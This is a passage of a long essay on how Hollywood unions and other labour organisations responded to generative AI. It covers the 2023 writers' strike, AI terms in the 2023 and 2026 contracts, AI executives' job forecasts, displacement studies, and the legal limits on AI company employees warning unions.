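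Friends on the picket line kept telling Rich they had tried ChatGPT and it was terrible. He agreed, but explained that OpenAI had trained it to be predictable and inoffensive. Dan had shown him programs the public could not use, and an older model called code-davinci-002 that wrote much better jokes. Rich printed five of its parody headlines, including one about a film director who insists on using the real Batman. He guessed that in about five years AI would beat any writer in a blind test.

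Rich told writers something useful, because those who had used only ChatGPT could easily have mistaken OpenAI's training choices for the limits of the technology. But his evidence was weak. He was selling a book, he had selected the headlines, and a headline is much easier to write than a screenplay.

He was also late. By then the strike was three months old and the demand about nine, and the demand did not depend on how good AI became. If the catalog's date is right, Rich had seen the technology months before August called the guild's staff. He or Dan could have given the union its earliest warning, but there is no sign that either of them did. (Whether an AI company's employee may lawfully show unreleased models to outsiders is a separate question.)

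### The studios refuse, and the writers strike

The guild proposed a ban on using AI to write or rewrite literary material, using it as source material, and training it on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. According to August, they said the technology was new and they did not want to limit their future use of it. Iwinski compared this to asking a man why he has a can of gasoline and hearing that he might need it.

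The studios had a point, since nobody knew what they would eventually want to do with AI. Julie Plec, who spoke for the guild alongside Iwinski, said she had some compassion for executives who did not want to set rules for something they did not understand. But she remembered the 2007 strike, when writers walked out for 100 days over internet distribution and won only small gains. Streaming companies had since come to dominate the industry. This time the guild wanted rules before studios built their business around AI.

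Brookings argues that federal labor law let the studios refuse to bargain over their use of technology. It is less clear that they could refuse to bargain over the part of the proposal that set writers' pay for working from an AI draft, because employers must bargain over pay. The guild could strike in either case. According to Goodman, the guild's leaders had at first seen AI as a future danger, but the refusal made them suspect that the studios already had plans for it. Some executives later admitted that refusing to discuss AI had been a mistake.

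The writers' strike began on May 2, 2023, and lasted 148 days. AI was only one of its causes. Half of television writers were earning the contract minimum, up from a third in the 2013–14 season, and streaming shows hired fewer writers for fewer weeks. Actors walked out on July 13, putting both groups on strike at once for the first time since 1960. In an August Gallup poll, 72% of Americans sided with the writers and 19% with the studios. Four studio chief executives joined the talks on September 20. The agreement was dated September 25, and writers could return to work two days later, according to DLA Piper (2023).

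Copyright may have made it easier for the studios to concede on AI. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human work, so a studio that filmed an unaltered AI script might not own the script. A bank that automates its call center has no such reason to keep a person involved. The studios also still needed writers. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created *BoJack Horseman*, thought the guild had to use this advantage while AI was not good enough to replace its members.

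The timing of ChatGPT's release also helped the guild. Lopez said that if OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT, the guild would have missed its chance and waited three years for another. August's committee could still have made its proposal, but members would have been unlikely to go without pay for five months over a product they had never seen. Lopez thought that if ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, studios would have had time to start using it, and the guild would have been trying to undo an established practice.

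### A studio hands a writer an AI draft

In the guild's contract, "literary material" means the treatments, scripts and other writing that companies pay writers to produce. "Source material" is existing work that a script adapts, such as a novel. If a company gives a writer either to work from, the writer may get less money, a smaller credit, or fewer of the rights that the creator of an original story keeps.

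Under the 2023 terms, which WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes, generative AI is not a writer and its output cannot be literary material. New AI text that a company gives a writer doesn't count as source material either, and cannot reduce the writer's pay. The contract defines generative AI as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material", according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

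Without the AI terms, a studio could have an AI system draft a high-budget film script for almost nothing, hire a writer at the minimum rate to fix it, and call the job a rewrite. Brookings puts the minimum at just over $160,000 for an original screenplay and just over a quarter of that, or about $42,000, for a rewrite, so the studio would save about $118,000.

Under the terms, the studio has to tell the writer that the draft came from AI. The writer still counts as the screenplay's first writer and earns at least $160,000. She earns the same if she ignores the draft and starts from scratch, which Lopez says is often easier than repairing a bad script. The studio can still use AI if it thinks the film will be better, but it can no longer use an AI draft to pay the writer less.

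All this depends on disclosure. An executive who passes the AI draft off as an earlier human writer's work still saves $118,000, and the new writer may have no way to tell. The 2026 contract reduced that saving slightly by setting a higher minimum, $57,500, for high-budget "page-one" rewrites, which replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. Even on those rewrites, hiding the source of the draft would save the studio more than $100,000.

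Under the other 2023 terms, a writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. The duty to disclose also covers AI-generated notes on a script, according to WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*. If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses AI and plans to use it. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, which may keep the guild from telling members what it learns.

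These rules protect the price of a script better than the number of jobs. In Labenz's *The AI Revolution in Hollywood*, an interview recorded during the strike, Trey Kollmer, who wrote for the sitcom *Ghosts* on a staff of 14, described what many writers feared would happen. One or two head writers would have a model produce the first drafts, then hire cheap freelancers to polish them. The contract doesn't let a studio impose this, but a head writer is also a writer and may choose to use AI with the studio's consent. The separate minimum staffing rules that the guild won in 2023 limit how far the staff could then shrink.

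The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The studios usually own the scripts, and the contract did not explicitly forbid such training, but the guild reserved the right to argue that it broke the contract or the law. Rogers said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that writers and studios were in a "weird alignment" because AI companies had also taken the studios' property without permission.

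### The writers' contract of 2026

Ulaby (2026) reported in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* that the next negotiation took less than a month. August now co-chaired the guild's committee. Its main concern was the health fund, whose costs had risen 13% a year since 2019. The deal should add at least $321 million to the fund over four years. In April, members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to the WGA.

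The contract kept the 2023 AI terms and added a rule about training. A company that licenses scripts to an AI developer must now notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask for a meeting about the license. Under the text that the WGA (2026) published, the rule applies only if the developer is an unaffiliated third party, the company is being paid, and the license is for training a commercial system that is open to the public and creates new material. At the meeting, the guild and the company may discuss "remuneration, if any", for writers.

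If a studio sells an outside chatbot company the right to train on 5,000 scripts for $50 million, it must notify the guild, which can ask for a share, but the studio can refuse. If the studio gives the same scripts to a sister company that builds AI, or trains a private tool for its own development staff, this rule doesn't require notice. Several studios belong to large corporations, and Amazon develops AI models itself, so the exception for affiliates could matter a good deal. The guild could still ask about such projects at the twice-yearly meetings, or use its legal right to information it needs to enforce the contract.

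The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The length of the contract is a bigger concern, as it was for the UAW's automation committee in 1954. August wrote in 2023 that the guild could not wait another three years to deal with AI, but it has now agreed to wait four before bargaining over it again. If Rich's guess is right, AI will overtake the best writers in 2028, about halfway through the contract. The guild may have judged that its members needed health insurance more urgently, much as the UAW put pensions first in 1949.

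### Actors and "synthetics"

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had to deal with two kinds of AI performance. A digital replica imitates a particular actor. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), the 2023 contract required the actor's informed consent and payment for a replica, and consent to use an actor's name and features to generate a recognizable face. A synthetic performer, or "synthetic", looks like a real person but resembles no identifiable actor, so there is no one to ask for consent or to pay. A much-publicized example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress".

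Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the actors' union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would require a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund whatever an actor would have earned for the role. According to studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had used a similar argument against the writers in 2023. This argument makes it hard for a union to act on an early warning, because employers say there is nothing to negotiate yet, and by the time there is, they have already invested in the new practice.

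The union accepted a weaker rule. Producers agreed to a principle strongly favoring human performances and declared that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the producer must notify the union, bargain on a strict schedule, and show that the synthetic is better than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects this last requirement to rule out most uses, since replicas and synthetics can do much the same things. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor would have earned.

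Nobody has agreed on what "significant additional value" means, so the rule is less predictable than a tax. For a role that would pay an actor $20,000, a producer would pay $20,000 every time under the tax. Under the contract, a producer who sees a 25% chance of losing an arbitration and paying $60,000 would expect to pay $15,000 on average, so the synthetic looks cheaper. At a 50% chance, the average rises to $30,000 and the actor looks cheaper. The first few rulings will therefore matter a great deal. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty itself deters producers, and that the process would take about a month, which is expensive for a production on a schedule.

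A less noticed clause protects the union's ability to strike. It bars producers from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without it, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors. The clause does not mention synthetics, and the writers' 2026 AI terms contain nothing similar for AI scripts.

The actors also won the right to refuse a producer's use of a replica to dub them into another language, starting with films and shows that begin shooting in July 2027. They got the same notice and meetings about AI training as the writers, with the same limits. In June 91.4% of those voting approved the contract, Screen Daily reported. Only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, so the result is weak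 evidence of what most actors thought of the AI terms.

### Evidence of enforcement

During the 2023 talks Michael Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the guild's bargaining committee, worried that studios might decide before 2026 that they no longer needed writers. The guild's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had since met with each major studio individually, as the contract allows, and had found no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on such material.

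This could mean that the terms are working, that studios have found AI drafts too poor to use, or that some executives are using them without saying so. The guild relies on what the studios tell it and on reports from members, who work from job to job and may not want to accuse a company that could hire them again. It has kept a permanent AI committee, co-chaired by Rogers, to collect those reports. The actors' new terms took effect only in July 2026, and it is unclear whether any producer has yet tried to justify using a synthetic performer under them.

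The 2023 terms did not address some problems that have since come up. The guild now tells writers to refuse to let companies use AI to transcribe pitch meetings, because the transcript would amount to an unpaid written treatment. And because the studios own most of the scripts, the guild has had to press its members' employers to defend them. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI firms from taking writers' work. In October 2026 the western branch joined the actors' and directors' unions in a brief supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

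## What AI companies and their staff have told workers, 2023 to 2026

The writers' guild learned about language models partly from a member whose friends worked in Silicon Valley. Few unions have a member with such contacts, so most depend on what AI companies and their researchers choose to tell them.

### The executives' forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he thought most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen" and that the first step was to warn them. Some later articles, including Mills Rodrigo's, left out "entry-level", which made the forecast much larger.

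Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI kept revising what they said, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, report:

| Date | Speaker | Message |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "A lot of jobs will go away", but people will keep finding new things to do |
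| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting class of unemployed or very badly paid people |
| May 2026 | Amodei | If AI does 90% of a job, people may concentrate on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done |
| May 2026 | Altman | He was "pretty wrong", having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, though it still might |
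| June 2026 | Amodei | Significant, lasting job losses may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

In his more hopeful statement of May 2026, Amodei relied on the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a contract and charges $2,000. If AI cuts the time to one hour and the price to $200, lawyers have as much work as before only if customers order ten times as many contracts. If customers order three times as many, 70% of the work disappears. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that new demand takes time to appear,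 so it might come too late for the people who lose their jobs first.

Amodei's May 2025 forecast has not failed yet, because its five years end in May 2030. But its range of one to five years means the crisis could come during a union's current contract or either of the next two. Amodei named industries, mostly ones with few union members, but did not name employers or products. Unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations, compared with about 36% in education and libraries, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

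The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June could be more useful to a negotiator. It advises companies that adopt AI to retrain and redeploy people, and to decide in advance how they will use the time they save "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions". A union at a company that buys Anthropic's model, Claude, could propose this as a contract clause and, if the employer refuses, ask why it rejects its supplier's advice. Anthropic also says it gives business customers tools to measure their workers' "growing fluency" with AI. A union should ask who sees those measurements, since a manager could use them to choose whom to lay off.

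Anthropic paid for this work and for its Economic Index, which tracks the occupations whose tasks people give to Claude. Unions can use both for free. The framework also asks the government to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers deploy their systems and what happens to the workforce. Reports with enough detail about industries and tasks might help unions more than any forecast.

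### Are the warnings advertisements?

Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after spending the day onstage promoting Claude's ability to write code. Forecasting that AI will soon do half of all junior office work also implies that the product is very good. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with its own money in AI, dismissed talk of a job apocalypse as marketing (Lichtenberg, *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, 2026).

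Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 strengthened this objection. According to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, the company implied in its investor filing that its potential market was $40 trillion a year, based largely on knowledge workers' earnings. Two months before the sale, it had published three economic scenarios. In the most extreme one, output grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job by 2030, and labor's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

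The filing shows that Anthropic invited investors to think of wages as its market. It is better evidence than an interview, since investors can sue a company over misleading statements in such a document. The magazine concludes that Anthropic can become profitable only by displacing an enormous share of the workforce, but that does not quite follow, because customers may also pay for AI to produce things they could not afford before.

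Amodei answers the critics by asking of the people who give the warnings, "Well, what if they're right?" He says workers are already a little better off if somebody has managed to warn them. He also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, and pointed out that this was against his own interest. The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity, because his competitors would pay the tax too and all the companies could pass some of it on to customers. It would also raise less than the trillions of dollars Axios suggested. Collecting $1 trillion a year at 3% would require about $33 trillion in annual AI revenue, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year.

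In May 2026, when their companies were reportedly planning to sell shares, Altman and Amodei became more reassuring, though one might expect forecasts that were only advertising to become more dramatic before a sale. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind on the evidence, or that frightening people had become politically damaging. In June Amodei was alarming again. Self-interest could explain either tone, so a union learns little by guessing at motives. It would do better to ask what the system does, which employers have bought it and what it costs.

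Even a sincere forecast can hurt the workers it is meant to help, because those who believe a machine could soon replace them may accept less pay, whether or not the machine exists. In Blakeley's *Meet the workers taking on big tech*, a representative of the British union United Tech and Allied Workers says companies are using AI as an excuse while moving jobs from London to places where they can pay a third less. The union often asks employers to show it the AI that replaced the jobs, and "it never comes". Any union can make the same request, and an American employer that cites AI to justify its bargaining position may have to provide information to support that claim.

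### Lessons that the companies pay for

In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, announced a partnership in which Microsoft's experts would brief labor leaders and workers on AI, and workers could comment on the technology as Microsoft developed it. This was close to the permanent arrangement Reuther had asked scientists for in 1959, except that these experts worked for a company that sold the technology. It is unclear what Microsoft told the unions in the briefings, or whether any union based a demand on them.

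The partnership led to a larger program for teachers. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced an AI training academy in New York City, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, or about $13 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said the academy would "put teachers in the driver's seat". She cited the carpenters' union, which trains its own members, as a model.

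Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy, hoped that if people could work out how to train teachers to use AI, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations" (Truthout, 2026). That would help workers in those occupations who need to learn the tools, and it would also help the companies sell to those workers' employers.

The AFT's academy trains teachers to use AI in the classroom. This could help a union's negotiators spot flaws in a product their school district wants to buy, but they would not learn what the companies are offering the district or whether the district expects to need fewer teachers. Kristen Nygaard and his colleague wrote their own textbook for the Norwegian metalworkers because they thought the industry's courses reflected the industry's values. The AFT has some control over what its academy teaches but relies on money from the companies whose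 products its members are supposed to judge.

Two of the academy's critics come from the teachers' labor movement. Lois Weiner, a writer and union activist, objected that leaders had agreed to the academy without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local in California, thought the national union was putting too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organizing them to bargain with school districts. Griffey's criticism matters more for bargaining, because knowing how to use a chatbot well gives a teacher no say in whether her school replaces a classroom assistant with one.

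In March 2026 OpenAI also announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, to train skilled construction workers. OpenAI needed these workers to build its data centers, so unlike the teachers, they were training for work that OpenAI would soon pay for.

### Researchers who published, and researchers who left

Researchers at AI companies have mostly informed workers indirectly, by publishing. The most useful example for a union is probably GDPval, a test from OpenAI. The company's economists chose 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each of which took about seven hours. Other professionals compared a model's work with a person's. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that, on a subset of 220 tasks,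 they judged the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to be at least as good as the person's 83% of the time.

A union that represents one of the 44 occupations can see which tasks a model does well and ask the employer whether it plans to automate them. But OpenAI paid for the test and chose what to measure, and each task came ready to do. A claims clerk may spend much of the day finding missing documents and calming angry customers before a task is ready to hand over. A good score therefore identifies work that an employer might try to automate, but not how many clerks the employer could do without.

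In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

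The dispute gave unions a reason to treat the company's reassuring studies with caution, but no new facts about jobs. There is no sign that Cunningham or his colleagues approached a union. (What such a person may lawfully pass on is a separate question.)

Anthropic's staff have disagreed more openly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder and researcher, told a conference on AI ethics at the Vatican in May 2026 that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". In July Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had not noticeably raised American unemployment and probably would not in the following year. He noted that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's classification. Both men could be right,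 because they were talking about different periods. McCrory's forecast is more relevant to a union negotiating a one-year contract, but a union about to sign for four years also has reason to consider Olah's warning.

### The Luddite Lab's guide to employers' claims

Some technologists who have left the industry work directly with unions. In 2021 Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a year after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. DAIR's Luddite Lab, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, publishes material for unions fighting automation.

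Only part of the Lab's team used to work at AI labs, although LRI Online, a newsletter for employers, described it as a group of former AI-lab employees. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, used to work at Google, but DAIR says her colleague Hannah Lipstein came from environmental and anti-violence campaigns. Much of the Lab's material comes from dozens of conversations with union members in journalism, entertainment, nursing and other industries. The Lab shares with unions what other unions have learned about automation, rather than what engineers know about unreleased products.

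The Lab's guide, DAIR's *Myths About Generative AI, Productivity, and Job Displacement*, comes in a full version and a two-page summary. It lists claims that managers often make about AI and answers each one. Another article in the employers' newsletter, LRI Online's *AI at Work Is Officially A Union Organizing Issue* (2026), complained that the guide blamed job losses on greed and dismissed productivity gains as hype. But it also told employers that some of what the workers' side says is true, and that they should expect unions to ask for a joint say over which tools get deployed.

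Negotiators can use the guide immediately, for example by asking for the measurements when a manager says AI will make everyone more productive. The Lab also publishes DAIR's *Case studies* of unions that have bargained over AI. These include the Ziff Davis Creators Guild, which won protections in its contract, and National Nurses United, which tries to get a committee controlled by registered nurses into every agreement. The material is free for unions. Foundations including Ford and MacArthur paid for DAIR's launch, but it is unclear who funds the Lab.

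Wiener told Reuther that the machines would be able to do the work. DAIR's *Luddite Lab worker resource hub* instead says that AI is displacing workers, but "not due to the actual ability" of the technology to do their jobs. This is a good reason to challenge a layoff that an employer blames on a system that doesn't work, but a poor basis for a four-year contract, because the GDPval results suggest that models can already do many professional tasks well. A union that expects them to fail may not negotiate over what happens when they succeed.

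### Job losses by late 2026

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, or 1,100 a week. American employers lay off or fire well over a million people in an ordinary month. In the early 1960s, John Snyder, the machine maker who financed the machinists' foundation, claimed that automation was eliminating 40,000 jobs a week.

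The count could be too high or too low. Altman accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also excludes jobs that a company cuts by not replacing people who leave, as Yale did.

Broader statistics show little damage so far. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no meaningful change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. McCrory found that month that unemployment had not risen more in jobs where Claude automates a large share of the tasks than in other jobs. The rate was 4.0% in November, though employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November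 jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

Young workers are the main exception. Tawil cites a Stanford study from November 2025 that found a 16% decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen such a decline. McCrory also found that companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes that AI may be partly responsible for the hard job market facing new graduates, but that its effect on total employment is probably small.

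AI's early effects seem to fall on people whom employers never hire, and a ban on layoffs would not help them because it protects only people who already have jobs. They also cannot vote on the union's contract. To protect them, a union would have to bargain for minimum staffing or a fixed number of junior positions, and persuade current members to give up something in exchange.

Forecasts of much larger losses often depend on task exposure, which researchers measure by dividing a job into tasks and judging whether AI could do each one. If it could do six of a clerk's ten tasks, they may count the clerk as highly exposed. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* objects that an AI model or someone who has never done the job often makes these judgments, that a job's tasks depend on each other, and that employers don't always replace people when they could.

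TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 of the publications that news articles cite most often. It found that 13 predicted or reported significant displacement, 13 found the effect unclear, and two expected new jobs to make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 alarming studies used an AI model to judge what AI could do, and some used the same model they were evaluating. TechEquity thinks the most careful studies were also the least certain.

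TechEquity chose studies for their prominence in the news, and some measure the past while others predict the future, so the even split doesn't mean that the alarming forecasts have a 50% chance of coming true. Its criticisms also apply to some studies more than others. The objection about unqualified judges has little force against OpenAI's test, which used experienced professionals, but the objection that tasks depend on each other still does. On the evidence of late 2026, a union can reasonably tell its members that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but neither the union nor the companies that build AI can tell them how many jobs it will take during their next contract.

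### Nurses, electricians and the data centers

In April 2026 the leaders of several large unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference in Washington. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Shawn Fain, the president of the UAW, compared the industry's promises with those made for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for the loss of American factory jobs. He also repeated his demand for a 32-hour week. Some UAW members had wanted a 30-hour week in 1953, when Reuther led the union.

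In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, Shapero presented the speakers' remarks alongside recent forecasts from AI executives. In one of these, from February, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said AI could replace all white-collar work within 18 months. The forecasts may have helped make AI a political issue for unions, but the speakers asked mainly for general protections and a share of the profits, which they could have demanded without hearing from anyone in the industry.

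Despite the unity on the stage, labor leaders disagreed about Sanders's main proposal. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centers until the federal government had safeguards in place. National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors supported it. Shuler said in June that the AFL-CIO wanted "guardrails on AI" but didn't think a moratorium was the way to get them. Weingarten, who had appeared with Sanders, also declined to support a national moratorium.

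The building trades opposed a pause. Data centers accounted for all the growth in private nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. Excluding data centers, that spending was nearly 8% lower in June than a year earlier. Mills Rodrigo reports that data centers gave Local 26 of the electricians' union, in Northern Virginia, many more hours of work and room for hundreds of new apprentices. The national union gave members a social media post that began "I'm a proud IBEW member". In April the building trades signed a labor agreement for a data center that Oracle and OpenAI planned in Michigan.

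Members of different unions stand to gain and lose at different times. Electricians are paid this year to wire data centers, and a chatbot cannot do their job. Insurance clerks gain nothing from the construction and may lose their jobs in a few years to the software the data centers run. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than the layoffs companies have blamed on AI. Even if the gains offset the losses nationally, few laid-off graphic designers could take the electricians' jobs.

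Members of the two groups argued in public in the summer of 2026. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the New York Times that people who want to keep using online services should support data centers. Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that unions should oppose the buildings because of the technology they make possible. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, worried about trading many long-term jobs for a short period of construction work. That is a sensible concern for the country, but construction workers always move on when a building is finished, and a union that turned down this work would not necessarily find its members other work.

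Many union members also have retirement savings that depend partly on AI's success, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. In 1964, "The Triple Revolution" advised unions to seek a say in how their pension funds were invested and to judge a company mainly by its usefulness to society. Today, such savings may make unions more reluctant to slow AI down.

The AFL-CIO has therefore concentrated on proposals that electricians and clerks can both support. Its Tech Institute, led by the former NLRB chair Lauren McFerran, is working with the Economic Policy Institute on federal policies to strengthen collective bargaining and unemployment insurance. Stronger bargaining would help a union act on a technologist's warning, and better unemployment insurance would help its members if the union failed to protect their jobs. Congress would have to pass these policies, and McFerran described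 its progress on AI by July 2026 as "baby steps".

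## What an AI company's employee may lawfully tell a union

Norbert Wiener could write freely to the United Auto Workers because he had turned down the company that wanted his advice and owed it no secrecy. An engineer at an AI company has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and can lose her job for talking. American whistleblower laws protect some people who report crimes or dangers, mainly to the government or their own managers. They give much less protection to an engineer who wants to tell a union that a lawful product will replace its members.

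### Contracts, trade secrets and dismissal

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to disclose the company's nonpublic information. The promise often covers facts that are not trade secrets, such as the name of a customer who has seen a demonstration. If she breaks it, the company can sue for its losses and ask a court to order her to stop. The promise normally continues after she leaves. For example, the economists who left OpenAI's research team could explain economics to a union but probably could not hand over unpublished findings.

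Trade-secret law adds a second risk. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. An unreleased model's results on insurance claims could easily qualify, since a rival would like to see them, unless they have been published. The company can sue both the engineer and a union that uses the secret knowing she broke a duty to keep it. If the violation was willful and malicious, a court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

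Most American employers can also fire workers at will, which means for any reason that no law or contract forbids. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* notes that a California employer who fires someone for reporting certain violations of the law would probably be liable for wrongful termination. But that protection depends on a suspected violation, and selling software that does a clerk's job is ordinarily legal.

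Even an employee with a right to speak may struggle to prove why she lost her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

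### OpenAI's exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the agreements would have barred former employees indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements.

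That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The signers asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also wanted staff to be free to voice such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. They asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed. The letter listed the entrenchment of existing inequalities among the dangers of AI, but not unemployment, and it did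 not include unions among the recipients of concerns.

OpenAI told former employees it was releasing most of them from their nondisparagement obligations and would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Later in 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. Anthropic, which had also used nondisparagement clauses in some departures, said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These changes made it safer for staff to criticize their employers, but did not permit anyone to describe an unreleased product to a union. The OpenAI scientist who showed unreleased programs to the screenwriter Simon Rich would have been safe only with the company's consent.

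### Acting together under the National Labor Relations Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the law that best fits a warning about jobs. It protects employees who join or assist unions, or who act together for "mutual aid or protection". It applies in most private companies, including those without a union, so AI engineers have fairly strong legal protection when they talk to each other about their own pay or the automation of their own jobs.

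In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who use channels outside their workplace or support workers at other companies. It added that the connection to the employees' own interests could become too weak for the Act to apply. AI engineers could argue that they are helping insurance clerks resist automation now in the hope that the clerks' union will help them later. It is unclear whether the NLRB or a court would accept this argument, since there is no well-known ruling on an AI employee who warned another company's union.

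The engineer would also have to show that she was acting with others. If she phones the union alone and tells nobody, the company can say this was a private act. She is in a better position if she and two colleagues have agreed to approach the union, or if she is trying to organize them.

Employees may generally discuss their own wages and working conditions, but the National Labor Relations Act does not give them a general right to pass on confidential product information. Nor does it protect every attack on an employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a labor dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who publicly called her company's model useless, without connecting the criticism to working conditions, could lose protection for the same reason.

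The Act excludes independent contractors, government employees, supervisors and managers. Supervisors include people who use independent judgment to assign or direct other people's work, so an AI company may argue that a senior engineer who leads a team is a supervisor. The people who know most about a coming product are therefore among the least likely to be protected. Employees the Act covers can win reinstatement and back pay, but the NLRB cannot fine the company for firing them.

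### The federal immunity for trade secrets

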